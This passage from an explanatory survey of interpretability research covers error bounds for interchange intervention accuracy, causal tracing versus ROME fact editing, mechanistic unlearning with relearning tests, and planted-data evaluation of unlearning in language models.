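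The researchers made every possible change to one or two of the six properties (the size and colour of each digit) and compared the network's answers with those of the intended algorithm, which uses shape.

| Networks | Number | Accuracy on ordinary images | Changes that the intended algorithm mispredicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour always matched size in training | 5 | 100.0% | 52% |
| Colour matched 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
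| Colour matched 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
| Trained to follow assigned rules | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
| Output bypasses the unit for the first digit | 10 | 100.0% | 52% |

The headline figure of 52% applies only to the five networks trained on images in which colour always matched size, not to all 50. These networks had learned to use colour, which nothing in their training discouraged. The 33% is also unsurprising, because the researchers had deliberately given the networks it describes other rules.

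To find out which algorithm a network used, Khanzadeh and colleagues listed 64 candidates. They repeatedly chose a change for which the remaining candidates predicted different answers, then discarded those that predicted the wrong one. With changes to at most two properties of the image, they never needed more than six tests. Whenever the true algorithm was on the list, the candidates left at the end correctly predicted the result of every such change.

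Each of the ten bypass networks had a unit that encoded the first digit's size, but the output depended on a separate part of the network. A probe on the unit would have supported the intended algorithm. Under all 64 candidate hypotheses, the output used this unit, so the procedure never tested whether it did. Even when the tests could include changes to internal units, the procedure ended in agreement every time, and every conclusion was wrong. Twenty random interventions exposed the mistake in 93% of cases. Researchers who choose tests only to separate their own hypotheses should therefore add some random ones.

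### Error bounds for a measured IIA

Khanzadeh and colleagues could run every allowed intervention. A language model has too many possible prompt pairs for this, so researchers test a sample, and the IIA they report is an estimate. Asiaee (2026) treats it as an estimate in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, where the researcher first states which prompts and swaps the claim covers. The true IIA is the average success rate over all the swaps covered, and the measured IIA is the average over the *n* swaps tested.

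If the researcher fixes *n* in advance and draws the tests independently, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Wu and colleagues tested their alignments in Alpaca on 1,000 examples. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is 0.043, so an IIA of 0.90 would mean a true value between about 0.86 and 0.94. Since 0.90 was the best result from many layers and tokens, the bound also needs a correction, and a simple one divides δ by the number of places tried. With 100 places, the bound would grow to 0.064.

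The formula also fails if the researcher checks the score during testing and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. A *confidence sequence* solves this by giving an interval after every test, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping times, with less for later ones. After 1,000 tests, its bound is about 0.095, more than twice the earlier bound.

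Asiaee gets narrower intervals with a method based on betting. For each possible value *m* of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the results will differ from *m*. After *n* tests with results Y₁ to Yₙ, the gambler has

(1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where each stake λ depends only on earlier results. If *m* is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out every *m* for which the gambler has reached 20. When most swaps give the same result, wrong values drop out quickly. To show that a set of 13 heads restores at least 90% of GPT-2 small's behaviour on the indirect-object task, Asiaee needed 102 tests with this method and 1,875 with the simpler one.

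Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Suppose that 10% of swaps are hard and succeed half the time, while the rest always succeed, so the true IIA is 0.95. If half of the tests are hard swaps, the plain average drops to 0.75. Researchers can correct this by weighting each result by that kind of swap's share in the original claim, divided by its share in the tests. Hard swaps get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and easy ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which brings the average back to 0.95.

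This works even if the researcher keeps changing the focus, as long as each choice comes before the result it affects. Asiaee also draws a fixed share of tests from the original mix, which stops any weight from becoming very large. Adaptive testing is better for finding failures than for confirming success. For one compressed image classifier that rarely failed, establishing a fidelity of 0.90 took 131 tests with adaptive testing and 64 without it.

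These intervals account only for sampling error. The same classifier had a fidelity of 0.99 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 0.69 when the chance was 50%, so even a precise score at 10% would have predicted the score at 50% poorly. Asiaee also distinguishes estimating a score from showing that the explanation is right. More tests on the addition task would have given a more precise IIA for the carry in Llama, but the alignment would still have been spurious.

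## Causal tracing and fact editing: whether the located layer is the best layer to edit

Patching can show that a layer's activations carry a fact, but it may be a poor guide to which layer's weights to edit to change that fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts to a range of MLP layers, edited one of those layers, and found that the edits worked. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, then compared tracing and editing fact by fact, and found that the strength of a fact's trace at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work.

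### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

Causal tracing is a form of denoising in which the corruption is random noise. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle", Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". They then restored activations from the normal run, one token and layer at a time.

The researchers used 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token raised the probability by up to 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. The effect peaked at layer 15 of 48. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs raised it by only up to 1.6.

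The last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. The MLP peak therefore locates a range of layers rather than a single one.

Meng and colleagues also tested specific paths by freezing the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values, then restoring the residual stream as before. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as it had without the freezing. Freezing attention instead produced no such contrast. They inferred that middle MLP layers process the subject's name and add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

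### A rank-one edit

To test this account, Meng and colleagues wrote new facts into a single MLP layer with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The first half of an MLP layer turns the residual stream into a vector *k*, called a key (unrelated to the keys in attention). The second half multiplies *k* by a matrix W to produce the layer's output. ROME changes W so that the subject's key, k\*, produces a chosen output, v\*, while outputs for other keys change as little as possible:

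Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that the layer usually receives. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key *k*, the edit adds the same correction to the output, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

Suppose that k\* is (1, 1) and that C is diagonal with entries 1 and 9, meaning that ordinary keys are mostly large along the second coordinate. The formula then puts most of the change along the first coordinate, where ordinary keys are small, so a key of (1, 0) receives 90% of the correction and a key of (0, 1) receives 10%. Without C, both would receive 50%.

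The researchers computed k\* by averaging the subject's key over short random texts ending in the subject's name. They used gradient descent to find v\*, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discouraged changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". This search optimises the model's answer directly and uses no information about how the layer represented the old fact.

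Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows the results, in percent, for 7,500 of these statements in GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer preferred to the old one | Same, on reworded prompts | Right answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
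| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well on all three measures, but its edits work in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change its answer when it is asked for Seattle's landmark.

Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalized best to reworded prompts around layer 18, close to layer 17, the centre of the MLP peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this match to confirm that the traced layers store the facts. But the match is between averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a particular fact is stored, it should predict which facts are easy to edit at a given layer.

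### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues tested this prediction on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect around each layer by restoring five MLP layers at a time, and separately applied ROME at layers from 1 to 28. Their main score was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

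Many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, the range researchers usually edited in GPT-J. Yet edits at layer 6, ROME's default, scored 99% on average. The tracing effect at layer 6 had a correlation of −0.13 with the success of edits there, so facts with stronger traces at that layer were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer explained 94.7%, and tracing alone explained 1.6%. Adding tracing to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

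The 94.7% figure may be less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves little else for tracing to predict. Reworded prompts are a better test because their scores vary for other reasons. On those prompts, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation. Tracing added only 2.4 percentage points, even though there was much more variation to explain, and about 70% remained unexplained.

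The best layer to edit also depends on what the edit should preserve. Editing later layers generally better preserved the model's other text about the subject, but gave worse results on the other scores.

### Five versions of the editing problem

Replacing a fact may be too different from tracing for the two to agree, so Hase and colleagues tried four other problems, some closer to what tracing does. They used ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads its change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one or five layers with a limit on weight changes. The table gives the percentage of variation in edit success that the choice of layer explains, and then the percentage points that the tracing results add to that.

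| Goal of the edit | ROME: layer | ROME: tracing adds | Fine-tuning five layers: layer | Fine-tuning five layers: tracing adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the right answer with a false one | 94.7 | 0.1 | 77.5 | 0.2 |
| Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 29.4 | 1.5 | 75.1 | 0.1 |
| Make the right answer less probable | 85.7 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Make the right answer more probable | 88.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 1.1 |
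| Produce the right answer although the subject is noisy | 42.2 | 0.3 | 63.4 | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with the last problem, which Hase and colleagues call Fact Forcing and which has the same noisy input and goal as tracing. They attribute the improvement to the noise, because in the other problems it made little difference which answer the edit targeted or whether it raised or lowered that answer's probability. Even so, tracing added only 3.2 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer would still work better than choosing the layer by tracing. They also say that Fact Forcing has little practical use.

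The third problem, making the right answer less probable, matters most for unlearning. Tracing added almost nothing on this problem with any of the four methods, even though knowing where a fact is stored should help in erasing it. A different way of locating facts did help in the unlearning experiments described in the next section.

### Why edits work away from the trace

One possible explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry information about the answer, but that information may come from earlier weights. The noise used in tracing may also exaggerate the role of the middle MLP layers, as Zhang and Nanda's comparison suggested. But matching the noise in Fact Forcing improved the prediction of edit success only slightly, and setting MLP outputs to zero in a run without noise predicted it no better than tracing did.

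Hase and colleagues conclude that where activations carry a fact is a different question from where best to change it. They still see value in tracing, which drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

Another explanation is that facts are spread over so many layers that an edit at almost any layer will affect part of one. The negligible effect of restoring single MLP layers fits this. But if this were the whole explanation, tracing should predict edit success for facts with concentrated traces. Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts for which at most three layers besides the strongest had at least half the maximum effect. For these, tracing added 0.2 percentage points for ROME. The sample is small, and restoring five layers at once blurs the location, but the result shows no sign of a relationship between tracing and edit success.

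Edits may instead override a fact without changing the weights that store it. A strong enough addition to the residual stream at one layer could outweigh what the other layers add. Hase and colleagues propose this explanation, and it fits ROME's success at nearly every layer. It is also plausible because ROME chooses v\* by gradient descent, which can return any vector that produces the new answer.

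*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a way this could happen. A rank-one edit changes a layer's output by Λ multiplied by a number that depends on the key, so at any one token it moves the output along a single direction. The paper shows that this is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction of activation space. It also reports one-dimensional patches that strongly raised the probability of a false answer, although patching the layer's entire MLP activation did not. If the layer had been supplying the fact, replacing its whole activation should have changed the answer too. These patches instead worked through the illusion described earlier, in which a patch combines an ignored direction with a normally dormant one. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect successful rank-one edits to exist in many MLP layers, whether or not those layers recall the fact.

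Overriding seems the best supported of the three explanations, but none of these experiments checked whether the old fact was still in the weights after an edit. Hase and colleagues find their own hypothesis a little surprising, because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream. They cite a study of BERT for the damage, but Meng and colleagues cite the same study to show that layers can be swapped with little effect. A more direct test needs facts whose storage site is known in advance, such as the planted personal data in a later section.

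### The best edit at a random place

Researchers can check a claim about location by making the same edit somewhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the result of this check can depend on the quality of the edit. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca, using questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of Alpaca's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They pushed each selected head's output in the direction from its average activation for false answers to its average for true ones, and the model answered more truthfully. Wang and Veitch tried the same push on 16 different random selections of 16 heads. It often had no noticeable effect, which seemed to confirm that the original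 heads were special.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the push with the best edit they could find. They trained the model to favour true answers over false ones while changing only the chosen heads' contributions. At the 16 selected heads, this worked about as well as the same kind of training without the restriction, but it often worked just as well at the random heads. The original push probably worked better at the selected heads because it relied on the same activations as the probes, so it was a poor edit wherever the probes were inaccurate.

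Even among single heads chosen at random, five of 24 gave results as good as unrestricted training, and none of the five had a highly accurate probe. The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may still have some connection with what the model treats as true. But a successful edit at these heads is almost no evidence that truthfulness is located there. The experiment covers only one model and one behaviour, and repeating it with facts and MLP layers would be useful.

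### Locating before editing in 2026

The usual procedure is still largely to find the responsible components and then intervene on them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise their survey of more than 200 papers, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, around these two steps. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field mainly lacks suitable criteria for evaluating its work and should judge interpretability by whether people can act on the results.

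Finding a faithful circuit doesn't settle where to intervene either. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present a library for finding circuits, testing them, and using them to prune or edit a model. They compared six methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit scored 0.89 when they patched it and 1.00 when they ablated everything else, yet its 15 highest-scoring components were 12 MLP layers and three heads outside the known circuit. EAP-IG's circuit scored 1.00 and 0.70 on the same two tests and recovered 60% of the known heads that the researchers looked for. The two circuits would give someone planning an edit different lists of weights, and the faithfulness scores don't show which list is better. In the paper's experiments, using circuits to choose what to change in a model did not always beat matched baselines.

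*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reverses the procedure by editing a fact first, then comparing attribution graphs to find the features the model uses to recall it. The graphs rely on a fixed approximation of the model, which becomes less accurate after an edit, so a feature may appear to change when only the accuracy of the approximation has changed. The paper warns that a wrong location can still look convincing, especially when it is presented as a ranked list of features with readable descriptions. Overriding is another difficulty because the features that change may belong to the route the edit created, not the one the model originally used.

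## Mechanistic unlearning: removing athletes' sports from three language models

The editing experiments above left open whether a model still holds a fact after an edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They suspected that an edit is fragile when it changes the wrong stage of recall. They introduced the term "mechanistic unlearning" for editing or unlearning that updates only the components identified by analyzing the model's intermediate steps. They tried it on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, which were mid-sized open models in 2024 and are far from the strongest models now.

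### Lookup and extraction

Earlier researchers had divided factual recall into stages. When a model processes the prompt "Fact: LeBron James plays the sport of", the fact lookup stage comes first. Early MLP layers add information about James, including his sport, to the residual stream at the end of his name. In the attribute extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP layers carry the sport to the last word of the prompt and turn it into the answer "basketball".

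If an edit to extraction makes the model output "golf" after "plays the sport of", the residual stream still contains basketball, and a different prompt may extract it. For example, a multiple-choice question requires a letter as the answer and may rely on other extraction components. If the edit changes lookup instead, basketball never enters the stream, and no prompt should be able to extract it.

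Causal tracing and attribution patching, which Guo and colleagues call *output tracing*, rank components by their effect on the output. They expected output tracing to favour extraction, because many facts share the extraction components, while lookup is spread more thinly over the layers. They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they blame the kind of localisation used, not localisation in general.

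### Two ways to find the lookup layers

The first dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. At each layer, Guo and colleagues trained a probe to predict the athlete's sport from the activations. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so Guo and colleagues took the MLP layers in that range as the lookup layers. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport. The researchers left these heads out because earlier work had attributed most of the lookup to MLPs.

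The second dataset is CounterFact, the collection of facts on which Meng and colleagues had tested ROME. Its answers don't fall into a few categories, so a probe has nothing to classify. Guo and colleagues used two rounds of path patching instead:

1. They patched the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the output, and measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They assigned the components with large direct effects to extraction.
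2. They patched the paths from each MLP layer to those extraction components. If this changed the logit difference by more than 0.02, they counted the layer as a lookup layer.

Despite the different names, the second procedure partly overlaps with output tracing, because it also measures an effect on the output, though only the part that passes through extraction. The first procedure doesn't measure a causal effect. A steep rise in probe accuracy makes it likely that something in those layers supplies the sport, but the heads that the researchers left out could also contribute.

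### The edits and the controls

For the main sports task, Guo and colleagues chose 16 or 64 athletes as the forget set and trained the model to assign each athlete one of the other two sports. In a second task, they trained it to answer golf for every athlete in one sport. On CounterFact, they replaced the answers to 16 or 64 facts, and in one version they edited the 64 facts in four batches of 16.

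They fine-tuned only the chosen components, with the loss

L = λ₁ L_injection + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_text

L_injection is low when the model gives the false answers, L_retain is low when it still answers the other facts correctly, and L_text is low when it still predicts ordinary text well. The λs set their relative weights.

A version that removes a sport without replacing it uses a penalty based on log(1 − *p*) as the first term, where *p* is the probability of the correct sport. This penalty approaches zero as *p* does. Plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, would keep rewarding lower values of *p*, even those far below what a model that had never seen the fact would assign.

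The controls were randomly chosen components, randomly chosen MLP layers, all MLP layers, and the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random choices contained equal numbers of weights. However, the researchers tuned the learning rate only for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, and reused those rates for the other choices. They also report that the best rate depends heavily on which components are trained, so some controls may have been at a disadvantage.

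### Asking in another format

The table shows the results when Guo and colleagues removed the sport of every basketball player. Figures are percentages of correct answers, and lower is better in the first and third columns. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam used here to check for side effects.

| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
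|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After the attribution patching edit, the model could still pick the right sport three times out of four when the question was multiple choice, even though the edit looks perfect in the first two columns. This is what one would expect if the edit had changed only extraction. Lookup did best on the multiple-choice questions and on MMLU. Training the whole model came within 9 points of it on multiple choice and within 2 on MMLU, so most of the spread comes from how badly the output-tracing edits did. The random control is of very little use as a comparison, because it failed to remove the facts even in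 the original format.

Lookup edits had a much clearer advantage on the main sports task. Only they carried over substantially to multiple-choice questions, and they beat every other choice of components by more than 40% in how often the model picked the new sport. When a whole sport was changed to golf, all the choices performed about equally, with lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice. On CounterFact, lookup edits held up best under multiple choice and did the least damage to similar facts. They also did best on reworded questions, except in the batched version, where editing a random choice of components worked better.

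### The relearning test

A model that fails every prompt may still hold the fact, since nobody can try every prompt. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state what complete removal would mean. Consider whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct:

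I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure, and I the mutual information, which is zero when the weights carry no information about Y.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. After applying unlearning to a set of facts, they split the set at random into two parts, T and V, retrain the model on T, and test it on V. The facts are independent, so learning T can't teach the model V. If accuracy on V rises, the information must have still been in the weights, and retraining only undid whatever was blocking it.

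recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They tried six learning rates for the attack, since an attack may fail only because it is badly tuned. They tested three unlearning methods. The first trains the model to do worse on the forget set and trains it normally on the retain set. The second, RMU, disturbs the activations in some layers when the model reads text on the unwanted topic. The third trains the model on wrong answers. For facts that the model had learned in its original training, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so the methods had mostly hidden these facts rather than removed them.

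The results were different for invented people's birth years, which Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% is close to guessing. The first version of this experiment had shown high recovery, but according to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the dataset contained duplicate names with different birthdays. Benchmarks that fine-tune facts into a model and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts from the original training.

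Deeb and Roger also checked whether the attack can find facts they knew were present. They taught the model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birth years. Accuracy fell to 35%, although the weights trained on the facts had not changed. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the remaining facts back to 83%, which showed that the later layers had been masking them.

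A failed attack is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger expect that the attack could fail if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because unblocking some facts would then not unblock the rest.

### Relearning after the sports edits

Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes in the forget set and tested it on the other half. Models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after causal-tracing edits, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

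The gap is large, but the 20% should be compared with chance. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time. A score below that is no evidence that the knowledge survived, and it probably means that the model often still gave the false sport it had learned. Low recovery can therefore reflect a persistent false answer as well as the loss of the true one, so the test is easier to interpret for deletion than for replacement. The samples are also small, since a forget set of 16 athletes leaves only 8 for the test.

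In the full results, lookup still has the lowest recovery, but Guo and colleagues describe the controls (the whole model, all MLP layers, random MLP layers and random components) as "competitive". The relearning results therefore distinguish causal tracing from the rest much more clearly than they distinguish lookup.

The other tasks did not distinguish between the choices of components. When every athlete in the forget set plays basketball, the facts are not independent, and retraining on half of them fully restored the other half, whichever components had been edited. On CounterFact, recovery never exceeded 7% for any choice of components. Either all the edits removed the facts, including the edits to random components, or the attack was too weak to recover them. Guo and colleagues favour the second explanation.

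They also tried a milder attack that left the weights alone and optimised the vectors at the end of the prompt to bring out the true answers. It mostly failed, except on the main sports task in Gemma-2-9B, where it recovered more than 60% after output-tracing edits. Lookup edits kept recovery below 40% on that task, but so did edits to all MLP layers or the whole model.

### From durable removal to "the fact was stored here"

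Guo and colleagues say that lookup edits change the model where its knowledge comes from, and they propose unlearning as a way to test interpretability methods. The inference is that if an edit changes only certain layers, and neither new prompts nor retraining can then bring the fact back, the weights no longer contain the fact, so those layers must have held it.

The step from "could not bring it back" to "no longer contain it" rests mainly on one task, because relearning was informative only for the 16 or 64 athletes. The last step has a gap even if the removal was complete in practice. The sport could be stored in layer 10, with layers 2 to 7 only assembling the tokens of a name into a form that layer 10 can use. An edit that garbled the early representation of "LeBron James" would then keep layer 10 from retrieving his sport. Retraining on other athletes would not fix this, because each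 name would need its own repair. Deeb and Roger's check with the two halves does not cover this case, because the mask there came after the stored facts.

The probe results seem to provide independent support. Guo and colleagues trained new probes on the edited models, using athletes outside the forget set, and then applied them to the athletes whose sports had been edited. After output-tracing edits, the probes predicted the true sport almost every time in some early layers. After lookup edits, they predicted it least often, and they predicted the false sport in earlier layers and more consistently.

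But the researchers had chosen the lookup layers *because* probes could read the sport there, so fine-tuning those layers to produce a false sport would very likely affect the same kind of probe. Edits to later layers can't change the activations in earlier ones, and in Gemma-7B causal tracing and attribution patching both favoured later MLP layers. Part of the difference therefore follows from where the edits were made. The result does show that the true sport is still readable after output-tracing edits, which helps explain why those edits fail in other formats, but it adds much less support to the claim about storage. A fairer comparison is with edits to the whole model or all MLP layers, which could have changed the early layers too. Lookup edits did better than these in two of the models, but in Gemma-2-9B these broader edits were competitive with them.

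The explanation for causal tracing's failure is also incomplete. For 16 CounterFact facts, Guo and colleagues counted how many extraction and lookup weights each method had selected. Attribution patching included 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 9% of those in the lookup layers, as they had predicted. Causal tracing included a smaller share of the extraction weights (30%) than of the lookup weights (36%). They then trained masks that set about 6 million weights to zero, to find out which weights training would pick for an edit. With the causal-tracing selection, the masks removed 0.15% of the extraction weights and 0.13% of the lookup weights, which is a tiny difference in the predicted direction.

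The experiments give fairly good evidence that editing early MLP layers works better than editing the locations that causal tracing identifies, but only weak evidence that the early layers store the facts. A second attribution method would not settle where the facts are stored, because agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out.

### Later work on where to unlearn

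Two studies from 2025 gave evidence for and against tying unlearning to specific weights. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on unlearning methods that update only selected weights. They concluded that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work, which weakens the case for inferring where knowledge is stored from successful removal. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but deleting them directly removed the knowledge and made the model harder to attack. The two findings are compatible, because some weights may matter a great deal for a concept even though training can suppress it by changing many other weights.

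*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead describes a method that confines unwanted knowledge to chosen weights during the original training, so that developers can remove it later. After the removal, attackers needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as they did after RMU. The method only helps developers who plan for removal from the start.

### Why some facts are harder to remove

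In January 2026, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, turned the question round. They asked whether a fact's circuit predicts how hard it will be to remove. They first ran an unlearning procedure to find a small group of facts that it removed easily and another group that resisted it, and computed a circuit for each group with EAP-IG. Any other fact then gets a score from how closely its own circuit resembles the two:

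difficulty = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

Here s_E is the similarity to the easy circuit and s_H is the similarity to the hard one. A fact with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it is fairly easy.

They tested the score on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Averaged over four unlearning methods, the measure of successful forgetting was 57.8 for the benchmark's usual forget set, 61.1 for facts scored as easy and 43.7 for facts scored as hard. Connections typical of easy facts ran between early and middle MLP layers, while those typical of hard facts ran through deep layers, often straight to the output, and sometimes through attention.

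This fits the idea that a fact is easier to remove when its recall depends on a compact set of early MLP layers. It doesn't test whether training only those layers would help, because Cheng and colleagues used circuits to choose the facts, not the weights to train. They also measured forgetting on TOFU by how closely the model's answers matched the original wording, without testing whether retraining would bring the facts back, so the facts that seemed easy to remove may only have been hidden. TOFU's facts are invented and learned by fine-tuning, a kind that Deeb and Roger found unrepresentative.

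### Circuits that move during training

Choosing weights from an analysis of the original model assumes that the same weights will still matter once training begins. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested this assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps* (May 2026). They fine-tuned the models on various tasks and recomputed the circuits during training. They measured how far a circuit had moved by adding up the absolute changes in each connection's effect on the output. Circuits moved substantially even for a task the model had already mastered, and the attention parts moved much more than the MLP parts.

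They then compared training every component, only the 800 components in the original circuit, and 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLPs. On arithmetic, both restricted versions did better than training everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random components. The benefit therefore seems to come from training fewer components.

For unlearning, they compared a knowledge task, WMDP-Bio, with a skill, induction. WMDP-Bio is a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology, and induction is the continuation of repeated text. The first column of results is the percentage of wrong answers on the task to be forgotten, and the second is accuracy on general questions the model should still be able to answer.

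| Task to forget | Components trained | Wrong answers on that task | Accuracy on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Induction | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Induction | Circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 |

The circuit helped slightly more on the biology questions than on induction. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation has looked successful because researchers mostly apply it to factual knowledge, which depends on MLP circuits that move little. They call this an "illusion of effectiveness", which seems too strong for facts. If MLP circuits do stay in place, an analysis of the original model is a reasonable guide to them, but it would be a mistake to expect the same for skills. The finding is mildly reassuring for Guo and colleagues' lookup layers.

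The table shows only a small benefit on WMDP-Bio, where the circuit beat the random choice by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on the general questions. The model got 73.6% of the WMDP-Bio questions wrong, close to the 75% expected from guessing, so this measure left little room for a better method to show an advantage. A relearning test could have shown a larger difference between the methods.

Location did make a clear difference in one further experiment on arithmetic. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, computed the resulting circuit, and then fine-tuned the original model again, updating only the components in that circuit. Accuracy was substantially better on both arithmetic and the general questions. A researcher would have to finish the training before knowing where to restrict it, so they suggest predicting the final circuit from the gradients at the start.

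## Personal data planted in known weights: the LACUNA test of unlearning

Guo and colleagues could not show that the early MLP layers stored the athletes' sports, because nobody knows for certain where an ordinarily trained model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose which weights would store the facts. They trained language models on personal data about invented people, letting that data change only the chosen weights, then tested whether unlearning methods targeted those weights.

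### Checking one attribution method against another

Boglioni and colleagues argue that it is circular to check a localisation by treating the weights a second attribution method picks as the right answer. The overlap between the two sets of weights measures only how far the methods agree, and both may be wrong. For example, two gradient-based methods could both favour weights with large gradients, whether or not those weights hold the fact.

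Chang, Thomason and Jia had taken a first step towards an independent answer in 2024. They fine-tuned only certain neurons on a text until the model had memorised it, then checked whether localisation methods could find those neurons. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), several methods did well. But in a second test, on text the model had already memorised, removing the neurons a method picked tended to impair the model's recall of other memorised text too. Chang, Thomason and Jia did not use this setup to test unlearning.

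### Planting the data

Boglioni and colleagues took 1,200 profiles from an existing collection of synthetic people, whose details appear in wiki-style articles, forum posts, reviews and similar texts. They focused on email address, birth city, phone number and driver's licence number. They used two open models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 billion.

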